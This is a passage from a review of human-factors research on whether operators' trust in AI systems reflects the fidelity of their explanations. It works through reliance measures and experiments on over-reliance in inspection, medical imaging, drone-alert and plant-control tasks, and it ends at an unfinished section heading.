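Asking operators whether they trust a system can replace a test of its explanations' fidelity only if people trust a model more when its explanations are accurate. A plant that cannot easily run a fidelity test might want this substitute, because a questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no replacement values.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

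*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work on automation in defining trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behavior, so an observer can record it. Either can occur without the other. A shift supervisor may distrust a diagnosis model and still follow it because nobody on the night shift has a better idea. An operator who trusts the same model may overrule it about a pump she saw repaired last week.

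More trust is an improvement only when the model is right. Someone who trusts a model completely will follow even its wrong diagnoses (over-reliance), while someone who trusts it too little will reject correct ones (under-reliance). Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

Whether a person can achieve this depends on the model's errors. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, nobody can tell a wrong answer from a right one, so the best policy is always to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the model. Judging case by case helps only if the errors have a pattern that people can recognise. A high-fidelity explanation could reveal such a pattern, for example by showing that a cooling alarm depends on the compressor's power draw.

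### What the questionnaires ask

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian and colleagues grouped words that people associate with trust, derived the statements from the groups, and treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale.

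The scale is less well validated than its popularity suggests. Expert reviewers in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for robot research, note that the developers tested single words, whereas the final items are whole statements. The original paper does not report how the words were turned into statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements at the time. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019) that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. An average above the midpoint is therefore poor evidence that operators trust a system, although comparing two groups who answer the same questions can still be informative.

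Trust and distrust may also be separate attitudes, and the US Army Research Laboratory has reanalysed data from the scale on that assumption. If they are separate, a single average loses information. An operator who answers 6 for both confidence and wariness gets an average of 4 once the wariness answer is reversed, the same as an operator who has no opinion and answers 4 to both. Yet a plant may want operators like the first, who are both confident and wary.

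Later tests of the scale have used large samples of people who were not operators. Von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues tested how well the scale works for AI in a preregistered online experiment with 1,485 participants. The participants observed interactions with a system and did not have to act on its advice. The SHAPE Automation Trust Index is closer to industrial practice because its developers refined the questions with focus groups from air traffic control.

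Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire has 19 statements. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists them, including "The system works reliably", "The system state was always clear to me", "The developers are trustworthy" and "I already know similar systems". Some statements are about the system, and others are about its makers or the person answering. A better explanation cannot change whether an operator already knows similar systems, so a study that averages all 19 answers may underestimate the explanation's effect.

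In 2023, Hoffman and others published a set of measures specifically for explainable AI, which *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants* lists among its references. The set measures satisfaction with an explanation separately from trust in the system. This distinction is useful because a satisfying explanation can be a reason to distrust a model. For example, a reader might be satisfied with the explanation that a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting", and stop using the classifier for that reason.

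Answers to such questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice. People who used the underlying evidence more in their decisions tended to report less reliance, so a low score may come from a careful user.

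### Measuring reliance from decisions

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the model's advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer. For numerical forecasts, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the model's forecast. If an operator expects a pump to last 30 days, the model predicts 10, and the operator settles on 15, they have moved 15 of the 20 days, a weight of 0.75.

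None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a decision before the advice and another one after it, and use only the cases in which exactly one of the first decision and the advice was correct. They calculate two measures:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches from a wrong decision to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first decision and right advice}}$$

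$$\text{Relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right decisions kept against wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a right first decision and wrong advice}}$$

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose an operator starts with the wrong diagnosis in 20 cases where the model is right, and switches to the model's diagnosis in 15. Relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. In another 10 cases, the operator starts with the right diagnosis and the model is wrong. The operator keeps the right diagnosis in 4 of these, so relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The table compares this operator with three others who face the same 30 cases.

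| Operator | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Agreement with the model | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.75 | 0.40 | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Recognises most errors | 1.00 | 0.90 | 21 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Switches at random in 70% of cases | 0.70 | 0.30 | 21 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Always follows the model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The first three operators all have an agreement rate of 70%, although one makes 11 mistakes and another makes only one. Adding 70 routine cases in which the operator and the model agreed from the start would raise all three rates to 91% and make the difference in mistakes even harder to suspect.

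The two measures add up to 1 for anyone who switches without regard to whether the advice is right. The operator in the example scores 1.15, only slightly better than chance, and would have got one more diagnosis right by following the model every time. But a simple count treats all mistakes as equal. The operator abandoned six correct diagnoses after wrong advice from the model, and in a plant one of those errors could do more harm than the five errors the operator made by rejecting correct advice.

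Relative self-reliance is also hard to measure precisely, because it needs cases in which the model is wrong. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases, an experimenter needs more than 1,000 decisions to collect 10 errors. With 4 successes in those 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.17 to 0.69. The experimenter can plant errors instead, but participants who see more errors than the real system makes may become more suspicious than an operator would be.

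Asking operators for a decision before they see the model's answer can also change the task. This suits diagnosis, where an operator can first form an opinion from the trends. It is less suitable for fault detection, because the operator may only look at the trends after the model raises an alarm.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used the two measures above. Another ten used a simpler approach that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had been wrong from the start. The two approaches can therefore give different results for the same behaviour. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments.

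### Do explanations make people more selective?

If explanations help people recognise a model's errors, relative self-reliance should rise. Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 participants. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), the explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

Two other experiments also found no improvement in people's resistance to wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with example cases made people accept correct advice more often than attributions did. But the relative self-reliance of people who saw examples was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another.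 People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If a model is usually right, people's scores improve when they follow it more often, so an increase in overall appropriate reliance is weak evidence that they have become more selective about when to follow it. These experiments also compared the presence or style of explanations, not their fidelity, so they don't show whether explanations with higher fidelity would have worked better.

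The same limitation applies to the largest summary of explanations and trust. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the discussion, and it is weak by the thresholds they cite.

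The narrow interval describes the average across studies, but individual results vary widely. Atf and Lewis report that 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly lie between about 0.01 and 0.38, so a plant cannot assume that adding explanations will noticeably increase its operators' trust. The analysis also combines 60 studies that used questionnaires with 30 that used methods such as interviews and observation, so "trust" does not mean the same thing throughout.

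### Accurate explanations of a model's mistakes

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied explanation fidelity to test whether trust follows it. Of the 327 online participants, 286 gave valid data. Each participant first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive ones, then sorted them again with a model's labels on the screen. The models were right in 97%, 76% or 3% of cases.

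One group saw no explanations. A second group saw highlights on the four words in each tweet that most influenced the model, and a third saw four random words highlighted. The researchers checked fidelity by giving the model only the highlighted words. For the 97% model, the influential words reproduced the original label in 98% of cases and the random words in 74%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the random explanations were worse but still somewhat informative.

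Reported trust is the average score on Körber's questionnaire. The right-hand columns show how often participants switched to the model's label, as a share of the cases where their own label was correct and the model's was wrong.

| Model accuracy | Trust, influential words | Trust, random words | Trust, no explanation | Wrong switches, influential words | Wrong switches, random words | Wrong switches, no explanation |
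|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Accuracy had the largest effect on reported trust. Every version of the 97% model scored higher than every version of the 3% model. Fidelity made a clear difference only for the 76% model, where random words lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2. No explanation raised reported trust above the level without one.

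Participants' behaviour did not match the trust they reported. The group that saw the 97% model without explanations reported the most trust but accepted the model's mistakes least often. People given high-fidelity explanations accepted its mistakes six times as often. Papenmeier and colleagues count switching to the model's answer as a sign of trust, but switching to a wrong answer is over-reliance by the definition of appropriate reliance. Accurate explanations of a model's mistakes can apparently make those mistakes more convincing.

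The evidence for this is thin, because each participant had only one chance to follow the 97% model when it was wrong. Groups averaged about 32 people, so 0.36 represents roughly 11 people and 0.06 about two. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and want further validation of the measure.

The questionnaire's predictability ratings may also measure something else, because participants seem to have based them on how often the model was right. The 3% model was a copy of the 97% model trained on reversed labels, so its answers were just as predictable, but participants rated its predictability at about 2, compared with about 3 for the accurate model.

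The experiment also cannot separate fidelity from plausibility, because random words both describe the model badly and look like nonsense. Either could have caused the drop in trust for the 76% model. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would accept an explanation that makes sense but misrepresents the model.

### Doctors, students and butterflies

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested whether trust follows fidelity by varying fidelity and plausibility independently. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on whether to adopt image classifiers. Each explanation had a heatmap, which marked either the relevant part of the picture or an irrelevant one, and a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The researchers drew the heatmaps by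 hand and made up the scores so that all four combinations occurred.

The first of three tasks was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on an X-ray, which doctors could be expected to know how to do and students could not. The second was to identify the sex of monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught to the students but not the doctors. The third was to tell two butterfly species apart, which they taught to both groups. This design separates knowledge of the subject from profession.

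Participants recommended or rejected each model on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows how much their ratings rose when the heatmap was plausible instead of implausible, and when the fidelity score was high instead of low. Asterisks mark the results the researchers found statistically significant.

| Task and group | Knew the subject | Gain from plausibility, at high and low fidelity | Gain from fidelity, with plausible and implausible heatmaps |
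|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, doctors | Yes | 1.81\*, 1.11\* | 0.82, 0.11 |
| X-rays, students | No | 0.23, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.09 |
| Butterfly sex, students | Yes | 1.50\*, 1.05\* | 0.50, 0.05 |
| Butterfly sex, doctors | No | −0.10, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.80\* |
| Butterfly species, both groups | Yes | 0.95\* to 1.63\* | −0.11 to 0.30 |

Participants who knew the subject trusted models more when the heatmaps agreed with their knowledge. This held for both students who had just learned about butterflies and doctors looking at X-rays. One doctor wrote that a matching heatmap was "more important than any F value stats" (the F value is the fidelity score).

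Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on fidelity, but the evidence is much weaker. On the X-rays, the students' gains from fidelity were small and not significant. The only significant gain came from doctors who knew nothing about butterflies, and whether it counts as significant depends on the threshold. The paper gives the threshold as 0.0001, which this result (p = 0.00077) would not meet. But the researchers also describe it as 0.05 divided by 36 tests, which is 0.0014, and the asterisks marking significance match that value.

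The doctors' preference for plausible heatmaps was partly reasonable. If an explanation has high fidelity and marks an irrelevant part of the lung, the model is probably using the wrong evidence, and a doctor should reject it. But a plausible heatmap with a fidelity score near zero should not reassure a doctor. The doctors rated models with such heatmaps 0.82 lower on average than models with plausible heatmaps and high fidelity scores. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but with so few doctors the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

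### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

Researchers can also compare explanation quality with people's opinions by scoring real explanations with software and asking people to rate the same explanations. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the model's output. For a plant alarm, one might say, "There would have been no alarm if the reactor had been four degrees cooler."

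The 167 online participants rated 85 explanations of models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They judged whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's answer seemed accurate. The researchers compared the ratings with seven automatic metrics, including the number of inputs changed and the distance from the original case. Completeness, the metric closest to fidelity, is the share of the top five inputs' SHAP importance that belongs to inputs the explanation changes.

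Across all 85 explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.307. It is called "trust score", but it measures how close the altered case lies to its new class in the data, not a person's trust. The other six correlations, including the one for completeness, were between -0.1 and 0.1.

The direction of the correlations also varied by topic. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity levels, several correlated positively, from 0.37 to 0.52, and for heart disease none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes in the mushroom explanations and richer ones in the obesity explanations. But they describe a rating scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Unless they reversed it before the analysis, the correlations imply the opposite preferences.

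Combining the metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and even the best kind predicted the ratings worse, on average, than guessing the mean. With 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. It shows that these metrics are poor substitutes for asking people. However, it did not measure reliance or trust in the models, and most of the seven metrics do not test fidelity.

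### If operators respond like the doctors

None of these three experiments included plant operators. The doctors reading X-rays are probably the most similar participants, because operators can also check an explanation against expert knowledge. If operators respond as the doctors did, their trust will mostly show whether an explanation is plausible, so it cannot replace a fidelity test.

Operators could even place more trust in the less accurate of two displays. An operator who judges by plausibility would presumably prefer UNIST's filtered display, which hides the parts of the plant that do not fit its flow model, to the full LRP scores. A developer who revised the system according to which version operators trusted more would then keep removing evidence of the network's flaws.

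Operators may not behave like the doctors. Han and colleagues included only experts who had correctly classified all four images in a task on their own, so they already knew the answer when they saw the heatmap. An operator facing an unfamiliar alarm may not know the cause and may have little to compare the explanation with. The doctors also risked nothing with their recommendations. Another difference is that an operator can check an explanation against other instruments or send someone to look at the valve.

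Operators also use the same system for months and eventually find out which alarms were genuine. Han and colleagues told participants that every image came from a different model, so nobody could learn from experience. Operators would learn how often the alarms are right, and accuracy was the main influence on trust in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment. But a correct alarm with a wrong explanation might still strengthen operators' trust in the explanation, unless someone investigates what the model relied on.

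## Controlled experiments on operator tasks

To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers must give two groups the same operator's task and the same advice, show only one group an explanation, and record what both groups do. Any difference between the groups then comes from the explanation. Some of the advice must also be wrong so that the experiment can detect over-reliance. The experiments that meet these conditions did not use plant operators.

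### Advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) came closest to control-room conditions. Its 47 participants, graduate students of chemical engineering with an intermediate knowledge of process control, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, in three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each.

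In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. A pump keeps drawing from the tank, so the pressure drops unless the operator adjusts the nitrogen flow by hand. If air gets in, it can form a flammable mixture. In another scenario, the main nitrogen source fails, and the operator has to slow the pump while a backup starts up. In the hardest scenario, the temperature control in the heat recovery section fails first. Adjusting the cooling water does not solve the problem, and the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague makes the repair on site.

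Both groups had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. One group also had a suggestion box that showed the root cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm, and a shortened procedure. When the procedure called for a manual setting, the box could also show the exact value.

Two models produced these suggestions. One was an influence diagram, a network of causes, decisions and outcomes based on expert knowledge and the physics of the plant. It estimates how probable each state *h* of the plant is, given the evidence *e*, and recommends the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

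$$EU(a)=\sum_{h}U(a,h)\,P(h\mid e)$$

Here *U(a, h)* is the value of taking action *a* when the plant is in state *h*. The diagram works with ranges, so it can recommend only a range for a valve setting. For the exact setting, the system uses a neural network trained by trial and error to keep the plant's readings close to their targets. The box displays the network's setting only if it lies within the diagram's range.

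The root cause in the box could count as an explanation, but it appears with instructions for fixing the problem. The comparison group received neither, so the experiment tests advice more than explanation. The diagnosis determines which of several trained networks supplies the value, but nothing in the box explains the value itself. The researchers did not test fidelity.

The group with suggestions reacted and recovered faster, kept closer to the prescribed control actions, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. However, the consequences of the faults, which ranged from a safe state to a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about equally severe in both groups. The size of the differences is unknown because Abbas and colleagues present only radar charts of rescaled averages, without a table of means or a significance test for each difference. The group sizes are also unclear,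 since the reported 23 and 25 add up to 48.

The suggestions helped less when alarms piled up in the reactor scenario. The recommended cooling setting changed constantly, and participants had to follow it while dealing with other alarms. Their control actions became less accurate and their workload rose. Abbas and colleagues had hoped the system would be particularly useful when there were too many alarms.

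### Did the suggestions reduce situation awareness?

The paper is inconsistent about whether the suggestions improved situation awareness. Its abstract and conclusion report that awareness increased, but the introduction states that it may have fallen, and the results and discussion describe it as lower. The group with suggestions scored lower on both awareness measures, which supports a decrease, though the scoring leaves some doubt about what a low score means.

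One of the measures is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which has ten ratings. Three describe the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four describe the attention a person can supply, including spare capacity, and three describe how well the person understands the situation. The usual formula is

$$\text{Awareness}=\text{Understanding}-(\text{Demand}-\text{Supply})$$

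The paper prints the formula as demand minus supply. Suppose two participants both have an understanding of 15, but the first has a demand of 9 and a supply of 20, and the second has a demand of 18 and a supply of 16. The usual formula, understanding minus (demand minus supply), gives 26 for the first and 13 for the second, so the first is more aware. The printed formula gives −11 and 2, which reverses the order. If the researchers scored the questionnaires with the printed formula, a lower score could mean better awareness.

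The other measure averages participants' answers about monitoring, planning and intervening. Abbas and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of good awareness, yet participants with more alarms tended to score higher. Dealing with alarms may have made them more alert, or the questions may partly have measured how busy they were. The dataset is public, so someone could rescore the SART questionnaires. Until then, it is plausible that situation awareness fell in this experiment, and the paper's group comparison does not support the abstract's claim that it improved.

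The experiment provides little evidence about trust, because only the group that received suggestions rated it. In that group, people who trusted the suggestions more also tended to react faster. One participant mostly ignored the suggestions and failed to control the plant, but still gave the suggestions a higher trust rating than a participant who had followed them. Abbas and colleagues suspect that this person thought following the suggestions would have led to a better result.

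Eye tracking showed that participants who received suggestions looked more at the box than at the written procedures. The introduction mentions possible over-reliance, but the experiment could not measure it because the researchers treated the advice as optimal and measured error as distance from it. A participant who followed every suggestion without thinking would have scored well.

### Nuclear tasks without nuclear operators

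Abbas and colleagues summarise a 2012 nuclear experiment by Hsieh and colleagues. In it, 32 graduate students with backgrounds like those of new operators had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event, with or without a decision-support system. The system reduced errors and decision time by 25% each and lowered mental workload. Again, the students received advice, so the improvement cannot be credited to an explanation.

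In a more direct test, operators would diagnose faults on a nuclear simulator with the same AI diagnosis each time but an explanation only half the time. A search of preprints found no such experiment, although journals or industry reports may contain one. UNIST's filtered display, which shows operators a physically consistent path of the disturbance, would be a good candidate for this test.

Two related papers use a nuclear plant as the setting for a game. In *Let people fail!* (2024), people with no knowledge of nuclear power learn to run a simplified plant and then have ten minutes to perform as well as they can. Some teach themselves, while others can ask a computer or a robot what it would do and why. The researchers chose a nuclear plant because most people know nothing about running one, which makes it easier to attribute what they learn to the explanations. An earlier paper, *How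 much informative is your XAI?* (2023), proposes using such a game to measure objectively how informative an explanation is, based on how many of the AI's rules a player discovers. The game may be a good test of teaching, but a licensed operator already knows the rules of the plant and needs help with a particular fault.

### Boxes around faulty chocolate

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, separated the explanation from the advice. In each of two experiments, 30 people from a university's participant pool inspected pictures of chocolate moulds. Each mould held 81 bars, at most one of which had a small defect. Before each picture, participants read a verdict from a supposed AI system, such as "chocolate is faulty". They then had five seconds to decide whether the mould was faulty.

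Participants saw a verdict in every AI-supported trial, and in half of these trials a red box also marked the bar that had supposedly led the AI to call a mould faulty. The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes by hand so that they could control each kind of error. Because there was no real AI, the experiment cannot test the fidelity of the explanations.

The first experiment used six kinds of defect, and the second used only fractures, which had been the hardest to see. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions.

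| Actual state and AI output | Share of trials | Experiment 1, verdict only | Experiment 1, with boxes | Experiment 2, verdict only | Experiment 2, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, verdict "faulty", box on the fault | 47% | 19.3 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| Fault, verdict "faulty", box on an intact bar | 10% | 17.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| Fault, verdict "okay", no box | 10% | 23.3 | 25.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
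| No fault, verdict "faulty", box on an intact bar | 10% | 7.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| No fault, verdict "okay", no box | 23% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. People almost never missed the fault when the box marked it. In the second experiment, when the box marked an intact bar instead, they missed the fault more than half the time, compared with 29% when they had only the verdict.

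In these cases the verdict was correct. Participants seem to have checked the box, found an intact bar and concluded that the AI was wrong, so they relied too much on the explanation and too little on the advice. Judging an alarm by its explanation is sensible if the explanation is accurate, but a wrong explanation makes a correct alarm look false.

Eye tracking supports this account. In the second experiment, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when boxes were misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds without boxes. They looked at the fault in 54% of trials with misplaced boxes, compared with 75% without boxes. Few participants skipped the search completely, and search time varied widely between individuals.

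The same habit worked well for false alarms. A participant who checked the box, saw an intact bar and pressed "okay" was right, and decisions took a second less than without boxes. A misplaced box looks the same as a false alarm until someone searches the other 80 bars.

Across all trials, the boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. The verdict was right in 80% of trials, so following it every time would have produced a 20% error rate. In the second experiment, participants who saw only the verdict made more errors than that, while those who also saw the boxes made fewer.

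Given the error rates in the second experiment, boxes would reduce the overall number of overlooked faults as long as fewer than about 55% of the boxes on faulty moulds were misplaced. This assumes that people would keep using the boxes in the same way even if many were wrong. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for some of the wafer classifiers suggest that a real explanation method can fail to meet even this lenient threshold.

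The experiments do not show whether people miss faults that a partly correct highlight leaves out. No mould had more than one fault, so a box was either on the fault or completely wrong. A partly correct box might do more damage than a completely wrong one, because finding a real fault inside it gives a person a good reason to stop looking. This would not matter in the chocolate task, since one fault is enough to discard the mould. In a plant, an operator who finds the sticking valve that an explanation highlighted may overlook a failing sensor it left out.

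### Dashboard or conversation

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) used explanations of a real model. The model, an ensemble of decision trees, monitors data from drones and their ground stations for cyberattacks, such as false signals or attempts to overload the network. It was correct on 81% of the test data.

The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but the paper does not describe them as drone operators. They reviewed 20 past alerts and made a decision on each one before and after using their assigned display. The researchers chose alerts so that the model was right on 14 and wrong on six. They included high-confidence errors so that participants could not simply accept every high-confidence prediction.

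One group saw only the model's output. A second had a dashboard with SHAP scores, charts of how each input generally affects the output, counterfactual explanations, and a tool for changing inputs and rerunning the model. A third could ask about the same information in ordinary language, and a large language model ran the tools and summarised the results.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
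|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but the conversation group was about as accurate as someone who always followed the model, who would have been right in 70% of cases. The dashboard group did only slightly better. People who started with the right answer switched to the model's wrong one more often when they had explanations, and most often in the conversation group.

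A trust questionnaire would not have shown this difference, because average trust was nearly the same for the dashboard (4.20) and the conversation (4.23). Participants rated the conversation slightly more useful (4.10 versus 3.90).

Nguyen and colleagues provide only weak evidence of a difference between the two displays. They test for differences among all three groups together and report no separate test of dashboard against conversation. With 19 people in each group and a wide spread of scores, the drop in self-reliance from 0.29 to 0.11 could be chance. If the drop is real, it may be because, as they suggest, fluent answers made the model's advice easier to accept without checking the evidence.

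The reported test statistics for reliance also look too large for groups of this size. A rough recalculation from the published means and standard deviations gives about 10 for relative self-reliance (the paper reports 38) and between 1 and 2 for relative AI reliance (the paper reports 11). The same calculation roughly reproduces the published value for accuracy. One possible reason for the discrepancy in the reliance statistics is that the tests treated several scores from each person as independent. With the recalculated values, the overall difference in relative self-reliance is still significant, but the difference in relative AI reliance is not.

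The dashboard looks less harmful under another calculation. If each alert had only two possible answers, the averages imply that people accepted about 4.2 of the six wrong verdicts without an explanation, 4.2 with the dashboard and 4.8 with the conversation. They accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts without an explanation and 13 with either kind of explanation. The dashboard would then have led people to accept more correct verdicts but no more wrong ones overall. This is compatible with the lower self-reliance, because that measure excludes cases where the person's first answer was wrong.

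The paper describes a deletion test of the SHAP scores, which replaces up to five of the highest-scored inputs with values drawn from the training data, but it does not report the result. It also does not report whether the language model's summaries matched the SHAP scores and other outputs they were based on. A summary that left out a contradictory input would have made wrong advice more convincing, so the conversation group's lower self-reliance could come from the content of the answers as well as their fluency.

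### Air traffic controllers and the rejected routes

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 21 participants. Eleven were experts with an average of 15 years of operational experience, mostly instructors at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The other ten were students about to finish their training there.

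They looked at pairs or groups of aircraft that would come too close together. A genetic algorithm had searched for a solution by generating many sets of routes, keeping mostly the best ones, and repeatedly combining and altering them. It scored each set by the duration of any conflicts, the length of the routes and the number of turns.

One display showed only the chosen routes and the instructions to give the pilots. The other added a heatmap of the alternatives the algorithm had explored, with green areas where aircraft would stay more than seven nautical miles apart and red areas where they would not. A controller could see, for example, that an aircraft had to turn left because going straight would cause a conflict.

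This heatmap shows options that the algorithm tried, whereas the attributions in the other experiments estimate the importance of inputs afterwards. It therefore has a more direct claim to fidelity. However, the software smooths the routes and filters out those it classifies as less relevant, and Cartocci and colleagues did not test whether the resulting heatmap still represents the search accurately.

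Each participant used both displays. The researchers estimated mental workload from the ratio of brain activity in one frequency band at the front of the head to activity in another at the back. With the heatmap, workload was lower (p = 0.034) and participants were more willing to use the system (p = 0.048). The heatmap had no significant effect on how much they expected the system to improve their work, or on a brain-activity measure of acceptance.

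Neither positive result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes. The display accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in the workload measure, while about 90% came from differences between people in the same group. Each display had one warm-up scenario and one measured scenario, so the results may also depend on the particular traffic situations.

In interviews, the experts ultimately preferred the display without the heatmap because it was simple and resembled their existing tools. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide important information. Several participants thought it was better suited to training and planning than to live traffic. The questionnaire also covered trust and situation awareness, but the results section includes no scores for either.

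The lower workload is hard to interpret because the experiment did not measure whether controllers recognised bad solutions. The heatmap may have made solutions easier to check, or controllers may have put less effort into checking them. Only a test that included some unsafe or inefficient solutions could show which happened.

### What the designs leave out

The only experiment here with industrial operators is too small to fill the gap. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) had three experienced press-line operators from a car factory respond to machine faults on a simulated control panel. One version showed warnings and error codes, and the other added causes, confidence information and recommended actions. Apak reports that trust was more balanced and situation awareness higher with the fuller version, but gives no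 scores for either. Because the fuller version added advice as well as explanation, the comparison can't separate their effects.

| Experiment | Participants | Same advice with and without an explanation | Tests responses to wrong advice | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde plant | 47 engineering students | No | No | Not tested |
| Chocolate inspection | 60 people from a university pool | Yes | Yes | No model to test |
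| Drone alerts | 57 people with AI experience | Yes | Yes | Test described, no score |
| Air traffic | 11 experts, 10 trainees | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Press line | 3 operators | No | Not reported | Not tested |

Even where the advice was the same, the explanation was not always the only difference between groups. In the drone experiment, the control group saw only the verdict, while the dashboard apparently also included flight data and network logs. This additional data may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

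All the evidence of over-reliance comes from people who are not professional operators. Trained operators might be better at resisting a wrong explanation, but training does not guarantee that they will. Müller and colleagues cite research on mammography in which computer-generated marks on healthy tissue led readers to clear patients who had cancer elsewhere in the image. In a related study, marks helped less able readers but made the most able ones perform worse.

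The experiments may also underestimate over-reliance because their systems were often wrong. The drone model was wrong about 30% of the selected alerts, and the chocolate system's verdict or box was wrong in 30% of trials. Earlier research that Müller and colleagues review found that people rely more on highlights that are usually right, and so make more mistakes when one is wrong.

None of the experiments varied the fidelity of a real model's explanations. Doing so on a plant simulator would require at least three displays with the same diagnoses: one without explanations, one with explanations that had passed a fidelity test, and one with equally plausible explanations that had failed it. Some of the diagnoses would have to be wrong. The correct ones matter as well, since the chocolate results show that a misleading explanation can make people reject a diagnosis they would otherwise have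 accepted.

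## Evaluations with working operators in plants

Operators from a copper-mining company, pulp mills and a power station tried out explanations for EXPLAIN, a European research project that ABB led from May 2022 to spring 2025. According to the project's final guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the researchers concentrated on whether people understood the explanations, trusted the system more and made better decisions, rather than relying only on measures of fidelity. The published evaluations contain useful evidence on understanding, but no measurements of trust or decisions.

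### Predicting a hidden forecast

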